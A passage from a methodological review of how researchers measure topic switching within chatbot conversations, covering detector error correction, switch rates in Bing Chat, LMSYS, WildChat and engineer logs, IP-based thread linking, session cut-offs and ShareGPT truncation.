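The scores reported by Sinha and colleagues suggest that false alarms were more common than missed pivots, although they describe missed pivots as the main problem. About 11% of the scored messages in the Wikipedia set were pivots. Combining that share with the paper's scores, which include an F1 score for refinements, gives a rough estimate of each model's errors. GPT-4o seems to have found nearly every pivot but also labelled about 11% of refinements as pivots. Because refinements were so much more common,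 it would have reported almost twice as many shifts as there were. By the same estimate, Phi-4 labelled about 40% of refinements as pivots and Mistral about 90%, although Sinha and colleagues say that Phi-4 failed to detect many pivots and that Mistral tended to treat joined conversations as one. Missed pivots were a bigger problem in personal chat, where o3 missed roughly 30% and Llama about half.

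These ten models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. Sinha and colleagues didn't measure whether replies were worse when a model listed old messages as relevant.

### Later pivots

A third version used the Wikipedia questions and placed a single pivot anywhere from the second to the twentieth user message. Pivot F1 fell for most models as the pivot came later, steeply for models without reasoning and more gradually for those with it. Over-carry varied without a clear trend. Sinha and colleagues conclude that later pivots are much harder to detect.

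Some of this decline could come from the way F1 is calculated. False alarms lower F1, and a thread with a late pivot has more refinements before it that a detector could wrongly mark as pivots. Suppose a detector finds every pivot and wrongly marks 10% of refinements, wherever they occur. If three refinements follow the pivot, its F1 would be about 0.87 with the pivot at the second message and 0.49 with the pivot at the twentieth. But later pivots were also harder to find for at least two models. Sinha and colleagues report that GPT-4o found a smaller share of late pivots, and that the problem was worse for GPT-4o mini.

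If detectors also miss more shifts late in real threads, long threads will look more settled than they are. A researcher might find that the switch rate falls after the fifteenth exchange and conclude that people settle into one task, when the detector has started to miss more shifts. The evidence for real threads is indirect because the test threads were joined together like those in DialSeg711, each had only one topic shift, and no topic ever came back. In a real thread, someone may have changed topic six times by the thirtieth exchange. Checking a detector on hand-labelled shifts from both early and late in long threads would show whether its errors depend on position.

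### Correcting the switch rate

A researcher who knows a detector's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the true switch rate from the measured one. The measured rate includes the real shifts that the detector finds and its false alarms:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If 8% of possible boundaries are real topic shifts, a detector with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity will overstate the rate by more than 40%. Among 1,000 possible boundaries, it would find 68 of the 80 real shifts and wrongly mark 46 of the other 920 places. It would therefore report 114 shifts, a rate of 11.4%, and about two in five of them would be false.

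Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With these numbers, that is (0.114 − 0.05) ÷ 0.80 = 0.08, or 8%.

The estimated true rate depends heavily on specificity, because most places in a thread are not shifts. With the same measured rate, the estimate would be 5.6% if specificity were 93% instead of 95%, and 10.2% if it were 97%. Sensitivity matters less: the estimate would be 9.1% if sensitivity were ten percentage points lower and 7.1% if it were ten points higher.

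The error rates used for the correction also have to come from similar conversations. Correcting a measured shift rate of 11.4% with Def-DTS's error rates on DialSeg711 barely changes it, to 11.1%, but using its error rates on TIAGE lowers it to 8.0%. Neither collection contains chatbot threads, so a researcher studying a chatbot log would need to label a random sample of that log by hand. Estimating a specificity of 95% to within about one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 labeled places without a shift, and more if many come from the same threads.

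The correction applies only to the total. It doesn't show which 46 of the 114 reported shifts are false, so the segments between reported shifts still have the wrong lengths.

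## How often real users switch tasks within a thread

Published figures for how often people change topic within a thread range from about 9% of the places where they could do so to more than half. Much of this range comes from differences in what the studies counted and how they chose threads, though users of different products also behave differently.

### Three logs divided by topic

Das and colleagues, and Nakamura and Eguchi, published enough detail to calculate a switch rate for each of three logs. The Bing Chat threads date from April 2023 and the LMSYS threads from that spring and summer. The engineers wrote theirs over two weeks in 2025, while building and running a large demonstration network for a trade exhibition in Japan.

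| | Bing Chat | LMSYS sample | Network engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads | 334 | 5,100 | 815 |
| Exchanges | 2,308 | 24,046 | 4,007 |
| Segments per thread | 1.51 | 1.81 | 1.55 |
| Topic shifts | about 170 | about 4,130 | 452 |
| Places where a shift could occur | 1,974 | 18,946 | 3,192 |
| Switch rate | 8.6% | 21.8% | 14.2% |
| Who marked the shifts | Three annotators | GPT-4 | GPT-4.1 |

Das and colleagues count a request and its reply as one turn, and the rates for Bing Chat and LMSYS depend on this. If their turns were single messages, the same counts would give about 21% for Bing Chat and 60% for LMSYS.

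The segment averages are less certain, because the table they come from may label shifts as segments, as it seems to do for DialSeg711. If so, the switch rates would be about 26% for Bing Chat and 49% for LMSYS. The lower rates, which assume the table does count segments, are easier to believe, because it would be surprising if half of all follow-ups met Das and colleagues' strict test for a boundary. They released the LMSYS annotations, so a direct count could show which reading is right for that sample.

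Even on the lower reading, the LMSYS rate is two and a half times the Bing Chat rate, although Das and colleagues describe the two sets of conversations as qualitatively similar. Some of the gap may arise because people marked the shifts in Bing Chat and GPT-4 marked them in LMSYS. If GPT-4 finds 85% of real shifts, its accuracy on Bing Chat implies that it also marks a shift at about 11.5% of the places where the topic did not change. It would then have reported a rate of about 18% for the Bing Chat threads, where people found 8.6%. If it makes errors equally often on LMSYS, the 21.8% it reported there corresponds to a true rate of about 14%. The 85% is only a guess. Assuming 95% instead gives a true rate of about 11%, and assuming 70% gives about 20%.

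Both samples also contain more long threads than an ordinary log would. Das and colleagues drew half of each sample at random and half from conversations with at least five exchanges. This raises the average number of segments per thread, because longer threads have more opportunities for shifts. At a constant switch rate of 20%, a thread of two exchanges averages 1.2 segments and a thread of ten averages 2.8, so neither 1.51 nor 1.81 describes a typical thread.

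The switch rate adjusts for thread length, but long threads still affect it more than short ones. In the LMSYS sample, the half chosen for length supplies at least 10,200 of the 18,946 places where a shift could occur. If people in long threads change topic more or less readily than others, the rate will be too high or too low, and the published totals aren't enough to tell which.

Nakamura and Eguchi counted all 815 threads, regardless of length, and gave separate totals for three groups: the experts who led the project, junior engineers who had volunteered to help, and specialists sent by equipment makers.

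| Group | People | Threads | Exchanges per thread | Segments per thread | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project leaders | 27 | 199 | 3.4 | 1.30 | 12.7% |
| Junior engineers | 41 | 506 | 5.5 | 1.64 | 14.1% |
| Equipment specialists | 37 | 110 | 4.9 | 1.63 | 16.2% |

The junior engineers changed topic about twice as often per thread as the project leaders (0.64 shifts against 0.30), but most of that difference comes from thread length. The groups' switch rates are close, and the specialists' higher rate is based on only 69 shifts, so it could easily be due to chance.

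GPT-4.1 marked these shifts, and its errors could also have inflated the count. With 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the true rate for all the engineers would be about 11.5%. At the same sensitivity, the rate would be about 9% with 93% specificity and about 14% with 97%. All the engineers were working on one network, so their rate may not apply to people who use a chatbot for every part of their lives.

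### The 90% figure for Bing Chat

Das and colleagues also estimated much higher rates from a preliminary analysis of 10,000 Bing Chat conversations, with over 50% showing several intents and over 90% covering several topics. These estimates are hard to reconcile with their annotated test set, where threads average 1.51 segments, so at most 51% can contain a shift. The test set also favours long threads, which should have raised that share.

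Both figures can be right if the 90% refers to labels instead of shifts. Das and colleagues later say that over 90% of conversations in the preliminary analysis had multiple "domains", their name for the 49 subject labels. A classifier that labels each exchange separately can assign different labels while the user is still on the same matter. For example, Marta's request for a cover letter might come under "career and job application", and her request for a less stiff opening under "writing, journalism and publishing", both of which are on the list. Her conversation would then count as having multiple domains even though she never changed topic.

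When Das and colleagues had GPT-4 label exchanges without first dividing the thread into segments, it relied too heavily on the current exchange and gave conflicting labels to exchanges within one coherent topic. It got both topic and intent right for 41.7% of exchanges, compared with 47.5% when it also marked segments and had to keep the labels constant within each one. Labelling exchanges separately would also explain why the figure for topics is so much higher than the one for intents, since a label has far more chances to change with 49 topics to choose from than with four intents.

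This probably isn't the whole explanation. Labels can't vary between exchanges in a thread that has only one, and about 59% of WildChat's threads have only one. If Bing Chat's threads were at all similar, variation between exchanges could not account for 90% of a random sample. Either the 10,000 conversations were unusually long, or single requests received several labels.

Researchers commonly label one request with several topics. For *ThoughtTrace*, a collection of conversations in which users also wrote down what they were thinking, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) told their model to apply every relevant topic. In one of their examples, a request to build a website for a fashion business is labelled fashion, business and technology. A conversation labelled this way can therefore have three topics in its first message.

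Reading 1.51 as a count of shifts would remove the conflict with the test set, but not the problem of threads with one exchange. Das and colleagues do not describe how they did the preliminary analysis, so the explanation remains an inference. Either way, the 90% does not measure how often people switch.

### New requests in WildChat and ThoughtTrace

Some researchers classify each new message by how it relates to earlier ones, rather than dividing threads into segments. The share of follow-ups that start something new is close to a switch rate.

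Two studies led by Chuanyang Jin differ widely in the share of follow-up messages that were new requests. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort user messages from WildChat threads with more than one exchange. Opening messages made up 27.1% of the total and "new requests" 40.4%, so 55% of follow-ups were new requests. In *ThoughtTrace*, 25.2% of user messages were opening requests and 12.5% were "completely new requests", which made up 17% of follow-ups.

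The categories account for much of this difference. In the WildChat study, a follow-up could be a new request, a second attempt with feedback, a second attempt without feedback, or praise. There was no category for building on the chatbot's earlier work. If a user is happy with a cover letter and asks for a matching email to the recruiter, "new request" is the nearest fit. That category also includes substantial rewordings of the original request. *ThoughtTrace* has a category for messages that "extend, deepen, or build on" the earlier task, and 76% of its follow-ups fall there. Without that category, many of them would presumably have been counted as new requests.

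Huang and colleagues found that 36.4% of later messages could stand alone, which also suggests that 55% is too high for topic shifts. A request on an entirely new topic can usually stand alone, so real topic shifts probably made up less than 36% of later messages in their threads.

The 17% from *ThoughtTrace* could be too high or too low. Jin, Li and colleagues recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, an online panel, and asked each of them to think of a daily task, complete it with a chatbot in ten minutes, and then do the same with another task. With one task per window, participants should have had little reason to change the subject, so some of the "completely new" requests may be separate parts of one job, such as flights and packing for the same trip. The time limit could also have kept people from switching tasks as much as they normally would.

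Participants in this study rarely used the "New Chat" button, even though a tutorial had shown it to them and they had to pass a short quiz before starting. At two tasks each, they had 2,116 tasks in total, and the dataset holds 2,155 conversations, only 39 more. The true number of extra chats may be somewhat higher, because the researchers removed a few conversations when cleaning the data. Users also made roughly 1,070 completely new requests inside a thread that was already open. Even if half of those were parts of the same task, people in this study were far more likely to continue in the old thread than to open a new one.

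Both studies also found fewer new requests later in a thread. After the fifth turn in WildChat, 83% of user messages were second attempts with feedback, so at most 17% were new requests. In *ThoughtTrace*, the share of messages that extended the earlier task grew as conversations went on. People may try a few things and then settle on one.

That may be partly true, but the threads that reach a sixth message are not a random selection. Someone struggling with one piece of code produces a long thread, while someone who opens a new chat for each question produces several short ones, so later positions contain more of the first kind of user even if nobody's behaviour changes. Comparing the second and tenth messages of the same long threads would remove this effect. The labelling may also become less accurate as threads get longer. GPT-4o, which sorted the WildChat messages, detected a smaller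 share of late topic shifts than early ones when Sinha and colleagues tested it on joined dialogues.

*OnePred* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how messages follow one another in WildChat but doesn't report how often users switch tasks. The paper trains a model to predict a user's next message, so it aimed to keep only messages that the conversation made predictable. Its filters rejected random topic jumps, along with messages that were unsafe, unclear or repetitive or that brought in private information. The main filtering stage kept about a fifth of some 148,000 English conversations. The rest can't all be topic jumps, and the paper doesn't count the jumps separately.

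After abrupt topic changes were removed, more than half of the remaining messages went deeper into the current topic. Around 40% either put the chatbot's last answer to use or moved to a related topic, so many users were still moving on to something else.

One example from Chen and colleagues has 13 exchanges. The user asks about protein in foods, then about numbness and other health matters, then about foods rich in a particular acid, then about recipes, and finally about collagen in the skin. Chen and colleagues count four clusters of topics. If the exchanges in each cluster are consecutive, the topic shifts at three of the 12 points between exchanges, or 25%. Under the strict Bing Chat rule there might be no shifts, because most of these questions have some link to food or health. The user next asks which foods increase collagen, a question that belongs to both the newest topic and the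 oldest.

Conversations that seem to come from automated programs are another problem for anyone repeating these measurements on newer WildChat data. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found many of them in the version with 4.8 million conversations. It treats a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations begin with the same 500 characters. Templated conversations make up 39% of the collection, and their numbers rise sharply after September 2024. Jin, Xu and colleagues used the version with a million conversations, which predates that rise.

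Templated conversations affect some measures more than others. Suppose they make up 40% of a collection and each has one exchange. If 30% of the remaining threads contain a topic shift, the share for the whole collection would be 18%, even though users behaved no differently. The switch rate would stay the same, because a thread with one exchange adds nothing to the rate's numerator or denominator. Templated threads with several exchanges would change it.

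### People who stay in one thread

The switch rate also depends on how easily people can open a new thread, and on whether they do. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web* (2025) studied teachers in Sierra Leone who used a chatbot through WhatsApp, which has no button for starting a new conversation. The researchers used a language model to classify each teacher's messages, in order, as continuing the current conversation or starting a new one. They also counted any message sent after a gap of more than 48 hours as the start of a new conversation. By these rules, 66% of the teachers' queries began a new conversation.

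That is several times the switch rate for the network engineers, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. A change of topic didn't count as a shift if an engineer opened a new thread for it, whereas the teachers' topic changes all happened within the same ongoing chat.

The switch rate within threads depends partly on how often users start new ones. Suppose each of the 105 engineers had been limited to one permanent chat and had asked the same questions in the same order. If every new thread they opened was for a new topic, there would be 1,162 shifts between their 1,267 segments, out of 3,902 places where a shift could occur. The switch rate would be about 30% instead of 14%.

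The rest of the gap between 30% and 66% could come from the teachers' habits or from the rules. A teacher who followed up on a lesson plan three days later would have started a new conversation under the 48-hour rule. A return to an earlier topic would also have counted as new, because the model compared each message only with the current conversation.

ChatGPT has a button for starting a new conversation, but some people don't use it to separate topics. David Deming, a Harvard economist who worked with OpenAI on a large 2025 study of ChatGPT use, has written that many people keep to a single endless conversation that jumps between topics. He did not say how many. He mentioned this because the team wanted to know what people use ChatGPT for, and such a conversation has no single subject to record.

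OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations on consumer plans. To determine what people were doing, however, the team classified individual messages. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), a model sorted nearly a million messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025. A message such as "a bit shorter, please" can be impossible to classify on its own, so the model also saw the ten messages before it. Deming called this a middle ground between single messages and whole conversations.

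This avoids having to decide where a conversation starts and ends. A week-long thread about a dozen topics can contribute a message about a recipe without the whole thread counting as a cooking conversation. But the results can't show how often people switch tasks, because they describe individual messages rather than the transitions between them.

The ten-message window can also include messages from before a topic shift. If it counts the chatbot's messages as well as the user's, it covers five exchanges. When Marta asks for 350°F in Celsius, the window holds six messages, all about her cover letter. A model deciding whether her question is about work might well recognise 350°F as an oven setting, but those messages would wrongly suggest that the question is about work.

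Four exchanges later she asks for a politer version of her note to the landlord. Her message doesn't mention a landlord, so now the model needs the context. The window holds ten messages, four about the spreadsheet and two each about the cover letter, the oven and the note. The two about the note come last, which helps. But "politer" could also apply to the cover letter, and a model that chose the letter would classify a private message as work.

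How often a full window includes a shift depends on the switch rate p. There are five places where the topic could change between the oldest exchange in the window and the current message. If shifts are equally likely everywhere and independent of one another, then

chance of at least one shift = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

This is 36% at the Bing Chat rate of 8.6%, 53% at the engineers' rate and 71% at the LMSYS rate. It would probably be higher still for the people Deming describes, since they don't open a new chat when they change the subject. Most of these windows would do no harm, because a clear request is easy to classify whatever came before it, but vague requests are more likely to be misclassified.

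A window of ten messages can also be too short. Someone who uses one thread for everything might return to a cover letter after a dozen exchanges about other things and ask for a shorter second paragraph. The letter would be outside the window, so the classifier's input wouldn't show what the paragraph belongs to.

The team checked its classifications against people's judgements, using messages from WildChat. This is a reasonable test of whether the model can classify ordinary requests, but a weaker one for endless threads, because most WildChat threads stop after a single exchange and so have no earlier topic that the classifier could confuse with the current one.

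## How WildChat rebuilds threads and links them by IP address

WildChat's server logged exchanges one at a time, so Zhao and colleagues later joined the 2,713,695 exchanges into 1,054,528 conversations. Researchers who want to follow one person over weeks or months then group those conversations by IP address. Both steps use some of the same information, but a joining error puts an exchange in the wrong conversation, while grouping can attribute a correctly joined conversation to the wrong person.

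### Joining exchanges into threads

Threads can be rebuilt because each logged request includes the earlier messages in its conversation. Zhao and colleagues matched exchanges by this earlier text, by IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and by request headers, which describe the user's browser and preferred languages. Some users' IP addresses changed mid-conversation, so the researchers relaxed the address requirement where necessary.

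Imagine that Marta writes her cover letter on the WildChat site while a stranger, Tom, plans a party there.

| Record | Address | Browser | Earlier text in the request | New message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Marta's | None | Draft a cover letter |
| 2 | B | Tom's | None | Plan a birthday party |
| 3 | A | Marta's | Record 1 and its reply | Make it shorter |
| 4 | B | Tom's | Record 2 and its reply | Add a budget |
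| 5 | C | Marta's | Records 1 and 3 and their replies | Make the opening less stiff |

Records 1 and 2 contain no earlier text, so each starts a thread. Record 3 contains the exact text of record 1 and its reply, and comes from the same address and browser, so it joins record 1. Record 4 joins record 2 in the same way. Record 5 has a new address because Marta's laptop has moved from her home connection to her phone's. Under a strict address rule, it would start a new thread, even though it contains two earlier exchanges. If the rule is relaxed, the earlier text and the browser are enough to join it to record 3.

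A new thread starts only when a request arrives with no earlier messages, regardless of time or topic. If Marta left the page open overnight and then asked about her oven, the request would still include the cover letter and would join the same thread. The rebuilt thread should therefore show the messages the model received, though not necessarily any hidden instructions sent with them.

Each successful match also creates one place where a topic shift could occur. If every exchange belongs to exactly one thread, WildChat has 2,713,695 − 1,054,528 = 1,659,167 such places. Missing 1% of the matches would add about 16,600 threads, and any topic shifts at those points would not be counted.

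### Edits, second replies and identical openings

Many chat interfaces let users edit an earlier message, which splits the conversation into branches. If Marta could change "Make it shorter" to "Make it longer", the log would have two records that both continue from her first draft. Putting both in one thread would produce a sequence the model never received. Copying the first exchange into two threads would count it twice, and keeping only one branch would leave the other as a fragment. If she edited her opening message instead, the new version would carry no earlier text and would become a separate thread, although Marta would consider it the same chat.

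A regenerated reply causes a different problem by making one chat look like two. Marta asks for a second draft of her cover letter and continues from that one. Her next request contains the second draft but not the first, so it correctly joins the record with the second draft. Nothing follows the record with the first draft, so it becomes a separate thread with only one exchange.

Exchanges from different people can be joined by mistake only if both the message and the reply are the same. People do send identical opening messages. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that 145,547 conversations in the larger WildChat-4.8M release began with the same long prompt, which asks for image descriptions to use in the image generator Midjourney. Replies to such a prompt usually differ in wording, so the conversations stay separate.

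Two people who send "Hi", however, can easily get the same reply word for word. If they have the same browser settings and one then moves to a new IP address, there is no way to tell from the log whose greeting the next message follows. Choosing the wrong one doesn't change the text or length of the threads, because the two greetings are identical. But the resulting thread starts with one person's address and continues with another's, which matters to anyone who uses addresses to follow people.

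### From threads to people

WildChat's public data include a hash of each IP address, a code that is always the same for the same address but is meant to conceal it. Researchers group threads by this code and treat each group as one user.

An IP address identifies an internet connection, which several people may share. A household usually has one address, and a university or mobile network can put hundreds of people behind a single address. One person can also use different addresses at home, in a café and on a phone's mobile connection, and internet providers sometimes assign a home a new one.

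Hicke and Tomlinson needed the histories of individual users. To remove shared networks, they dropped every address associated with more than three countries, states or languages, and every address with more than 161 conversations, the highest count that at least ten addresses shared. This removed only 3,099 addresses (fewer than 0.2%) but about 677,000 conversations (about 21%), leaving 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses.

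These rules catch large shared networks but can miss small ones, such as three housemates who all write in English. They would also flag a single translator working in four languages. One person could exceed the limit of 161 by opening two chats a week throughout the 875 days the data cover.

No filter of this kind can reunite one person's several addresses, so a heavy user whose threads are spread over five addresses appears as five light users. The remaining data average 1.4 conversations per address, which could mean that most people visited once or that many came back from a different address. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge both kinds of error and treat their results for individual WildChat users with caution. They also studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which identifies users by logins and cookies, and found that people active on more days also held more conversations per day and wrote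 more messages in each. WildChat showed a jump between addresses active on one day and those active on two or more, but no steady rise after that. The researchers suggest that imprecise identification may be part of the reason.

Some addresses seem to belong to a single writer. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied the opening messages from 2,032 WildChat addresses, each with at least ten threads (which they call sessions) over at least 15 days. They separated the wording of each request from the task. At addresses where "please" appeared in the first five opening messages, it appeared in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% at other addresses. A changing group of users would be unlikely to keep up such a habit. But these addresses were selected for prolonged use, so we can infer little from them about the many that appear only once.

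### Templates in WildChat-4.8M

The public release of WildChat-4.8M holds about 3.2 million conversations. It leaves out those flagged as toxic (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026, *Worth the Wait?*). Templated conversations make up 39% of the release, or about 1.25 million. Hicke and Tomlinson found 774 templates, and the ten most common account for over 15% of all conversations.

The most common opening prompt, which starts 200,698 conversations, tells the model to be "Zexy", a member of a group chat on the gaming platform Blockman Go. Others have the model translate recipes into French, label terms in financial texts, or decide whether a text is a job description. Software probably sent most of these prompts, using the free service to process one item after another.

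A template doesn't prove that a program was involved. Nine of the top ten templates occur mostly in sharp spikes after September 2024, but the Midjourney prompt does not, and many people may have copied it from the same place. The rule looks for identical first 500 characters, so it also misses some programs, such as one that puts the text to be translated at the start of its prompt. Removing the templates shrank the spikes by more than half, but the numbers of conversations and addresses remained abnormally high.

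The spikes also make it harder to link threads to people. The number of different addresses rose along with the number of conversations, and a smaller share of conversations came from addresses seen before. If a program spreads its requests over thousands of addresses, each address has too few conversations to exceed the limit of 161, so the program looks like thousands of brief visitors. The total of 1.83 million addresses includes this period, so it can't be treated as a count of people. For their main analysis, Hicke and Tomlinson used only conversations before September 2024. They kept the templated conversations from that earlier period and found that removing them made little difference to the trends.

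### How further filters reshape the data

Researchers often filter WildChat again. Zhang, Kim and Deng (2025), in *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights*, tested whether models could answer questions about trends across thousands of conversations, such as what people in one region were worried about. They removed near-duplicates and conversations longer than 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), and kept only users with at least ten interactions. These steps left 182,330 conversations.

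WildChat identifies users by IP address and headers together. This can separate two housemates who use different browsers, but it also counts one person who uses a phone and a laptop as two users. If the headers include the browser's version number, a browser update could also turn one user into two.

The length and activity filters also favour people who separate their tasks. Suppose two users each have 40 exchanges of about 500 tokens. Ana opens a new chat for each of 20 questions, so her threads average about 1,000 tokens and all of them stay. Ben puts everything in one thread of about 20,000 tokens, so the length filter removes all his data. Zhu and colleagues would exclude him too, because they dropped users with three or fewer threads.

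One filter can also cause another to remove more conversations. A third user might have 12 conversations, three of them over the length limit. If the length filter comes first and an "interaction" means a conversation, the user has only nine left, which is too few, so the filters remove those as well. This is a problem for a study of topic shifts because it removes many of the threads with the most room for them, though it matters little for a benchmark about popular topics.

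### Grouping threads into sessions

Once a researcher has linked the threads, idle time can divide them into sessions. For each reply, WildChat's logs record when OpenAI's service created it and when WildChat's server had fully received it. The researcher can put all the exchanges from one address in time order, regardless of thread, and start a new session wherever the gap between the end of one reply and the creation of the next exceeds a chosen cut-off. Most of the gap is time spent reading, thinking and typing. Replies are rarely slow enough to matter, as only 26 of the more than five million that Chen and colleagues examined for their study of waiting times took over ten minutes.

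Linking errors affect the sessions too. Marta's log has a break from 09:24 to 10:09. If a housemate sent one message from the same address at 09:45, the gaps would be 21 and 24 minutes, and a 30-minute rule would no longer find a break. If Marta changed networks while working, her session would end at that moment and a new one would begin under a second "user". Continuous activity can also look like two sessions if the public release leaves out a thread flagged as toxic, because the missing thread leaves a gap.

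The 30-minute rule comes from research on web browsing. According to Halfaker and colleagues, early researchers took the average gap between a user's actions, added 1.5 standard deviations and got 25.5 minutes, which later work rounded up to 30. *SkyServer Traffic Report*, a study of a public astronomy website, applied the rule to page views grouped by IP address. About 98% of the gaps were shorter than 30 minutes, but the researchers called the cut-off arbitrary. Longer gaps were steadily rarer, with no obvious length that separated pauses within a visit from breaks between visits.

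Search engine researchers compared such rules with what people were trying to do. *Segmentation of Search Topics in Query Logs* (Klinkner and Jones, 2011), a patent granted to Yahoo, distinguishes a mission, such as planning a holiday, from the goals within it, such as finding a hotel. Its example is a log of 17 searches from one night in April 2007. The first ten are about hiking around San Francisco and the last seven are about car repairs. The goal changes at 11 of the 16 gaps between searches, and the mission changes at one of those 11.

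| Cut-off | Sessions | Searches in each | Mission changes found | Goal changes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2 | 10, 7 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 11 |
| 15 minutes | 5 | 5, 3, 2, 1, 6 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 11 |

The 30-minute rule separates hiking from car repairs perfectly, because the user was away for nearly three hours between them. The 15-minute rule detects three more goal changes but splits both missions.

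No time cut-off could group all the searches correctly by goal. The user moved from one park to another in three seconds, but once paused for eight minutes between two searches for the same car body shop. Separating the two parks would require a cut-off below three seconds, which would split the log at every gap. The user also returned twice to a general search for hikes after looking up particular parks, and a timeout can't reconnect those searches.

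In a 2008 paper, Jones and Klinkner reported the same weakness in a larger sample of Yahoo searches. Timeouts of any length had a precision of at most 70%, so at least three in ten of the boundaries they marked were wrong. About 17% of tasks were interleaved with others. Using other clues, such as words shared by two searches, Jones and Klinkner identified the finer boundaries with up to 92% accuracy.

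Another approach adjusts the boundaries to each person's habits. *Identification of User Sessions with Hierarchical Agglomerative Clustering* describes a method that groups each user's searches into bursts of activity. On AOL search logs, its session boundaries matched people's judgements 98% of the time. That figure is compatible with the 70%, which concerns tasks rather than sessions. The method would be hard to use on most of WildChat, because one or two short threads from an address are little evidence of its user's habits.

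The choice of cut-off seems to affect the number of ChatGPT sessions only modestly. Shi and colleagues counted 409,133 sessions in 263,008 conversations under their one-hour rule. A 30-minute rule gave 4.9% more sessions, and a two-hour rule gave 4.4% fewer. In about 36% of the sessions, the household returned to a conversation it had already opened that month. Some people may only have reread an old answer, since the data record when a conversation was loaded, not when someone sent a message.

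Li and colleagues also checked whether the cut-off affected the result of their experiment, in which they gave some users a chatbot with a more personal manner. These users had 7.3% more sessions than the others under a 60-minute rule and 7.1% more under a 90-minute rule.

Stable counts like these give some confidence in comparisons between groups of users, but they don't show that sessions correspond to tasks. In the log of 17 searches, any cut-off from 21 minutes to two and three-quarter hours gives the same two sessions and misses the same ten changes of goal.

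## What shared-link collections such as ShareGPT leave out

A collection of shared links holds only threads that someone chose to publish, and usually only the part of each thread that existed when they published it. WildChat's server, by contrast, recorded exchanges as they happened.

### How a shared link works

According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a link shared from a personal account shows the messages that were in the thread when the user created the link. Later messages don't appear until the user selects "Update link". Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* also describes the public copy of a Claude chat as a snapshot, which leaves out any files the user attached.

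Suppose Marta had shared her first thread after exchange 3 so that a friend could read the cover letter. The link would show three exchanges and no topic shifts, because the other five exchanges and all three shifts came later. A researcher who found the link couldn't tell that the thread went on.

ChatGPT users can also share a single reply without the rest of the thread. Anyone who opens a ChatGPT link can continue the conversation as a new thread in their own account. If they share that longer version, a collection could include two threads with the same opening, one of them containing messages from two people. A topic shift in that thread might only mark where the second person took over. Claude's public links are view-only, so this can't happen with them.

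Public collections of shared links contain no threads from company workspaces, because only members of the same workspace can open those links. The collections are therefore unaffected by a conflict between OpenAI's help pages. The general page says that links from company accounts can include later messages, while OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ (Enterprise Version)* says that later messages don't appear automatically.

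### From ShareGPT to Vicuna

To train a chatbot called Vicuna, LMSYS, the research group behind LMSYS-Chat-1M, downloaded about 70,000 threads through ShareGPT's public API. It removed some inappropriate or low-quality threads and split long ones to fit the model's limit of 2,048 tokens (*Vicuna*, 2023). Three months later, LMSYS cut the same conversations at about 16,000 tokens to train a model that could take in more text (*How Long Can Open-Source LLMs Truly Promise on Context Length?*, 2023). The length of a training "conversation" therefore depended partly on the model's limit.

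LMSYS had no plan to release its data, so researchers rely on files that other people made. The *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K* describes one of these as about 90,000 conversations scraped through the API before it closed. An anonymous account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, published another widely used file in which long conversations are already split into pieces.

*CASTILLO* (Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman, 2025) took prompts from the second file to study how long models' replies are. Of the file's 94,145 records, 550 contained no conversation and 58,827 began with a user's message. The other 34,768, or 37% of the non-empty records, apparently began partway through a thread with a reply from the chatbot. The researchers discarded these. But a piece from the middle of a thread can also begin with a user's message, so some of the "opening" prompts they kept may be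 follow-ups such as "make it shorter".

LMSYS published its splitting script, which shows how the pieces of a thread relate to each other. One version of the script adds up a thread's tokens one exchange at a time and starts a new piece when the next exchange would take the total over the limit. It labels each piece with the thread's ID and the position of the piece's first message, counting from zero. If only the first three exchanges (six messages) of thread "abc" fit within the limit, they become "abc_0", and the next piece is "abc_6".

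Anyone with these labels can put the pieces back in order and check for gaps between them, but they can't always recover the end of the thread. If the last exchange doesn't fit, this version of the script closes the piece before it and never saves that exchange, so the thread looks complete. An opening exchange that is over the limit by itself also produces an empty record, which may explain some of the 550. This version only cuts between exchanges, so it can't have produced the pieces that begin with a chatbot message. Whoever made the file probably used a different version.

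LMSYS also published a script for cleaning the threads before splitting them, and some of its rules affect long threads more than short ones. It drops a whole thread if any message contains "OpenAI" or "ChatGPT". If 1% of messages contained one of those words, independently of each other, the rule would remove 2% of threads with two messages and 33% of threads with 40. The script also drops a thread if it has already kept one with the same first exchange. If someone shared a thread and later shared a longer version under a new link, the script could drop the longer one. It also deletes counters such as "2 / 3", which ChatGPT showed when a user had asked for several versions of a reply, so the cleaned text no longer shows where a thread branched.

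A thread can therefore lose material at three stages.

| Who shortens the thread | What goes missing | Can a researcher tell? |
|---|---|---|
| The sharer | Everything after the moment of sharing, or everything except one reply | Rarely |
| The scraper | Threads and messages that the software can't read or rejects, and any later updates | Sometimes, for example when a message has no reply |
| The training script | The link between pieces of one thread, and sometimes the last exchange | Often, if the labels survive |

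These losses affect the switch rate differently. If Marta shares early, the later exchanges and any topic shifts in them are missing, so the rate changes only if she switches more or less often after sharing than before. The training script keeps most exchanges but makes the first one in each piece look like the start of a thread, so a topic shift there isn't counted. The script splits conversations without regard to topic, so it can also cut a single task in half.

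Some users of the split file shorten it further. vLLM, a program for running language models, includes a speed test based on ShareGPT. According to a reply in the forum thread *ShareGPT implementation*, the test uses only the first two messages of each record, regardless of who wrote them. If a record begins with a chatbot message, the test would treat that reply as the user's request.

### How long ShareGPT's threads were

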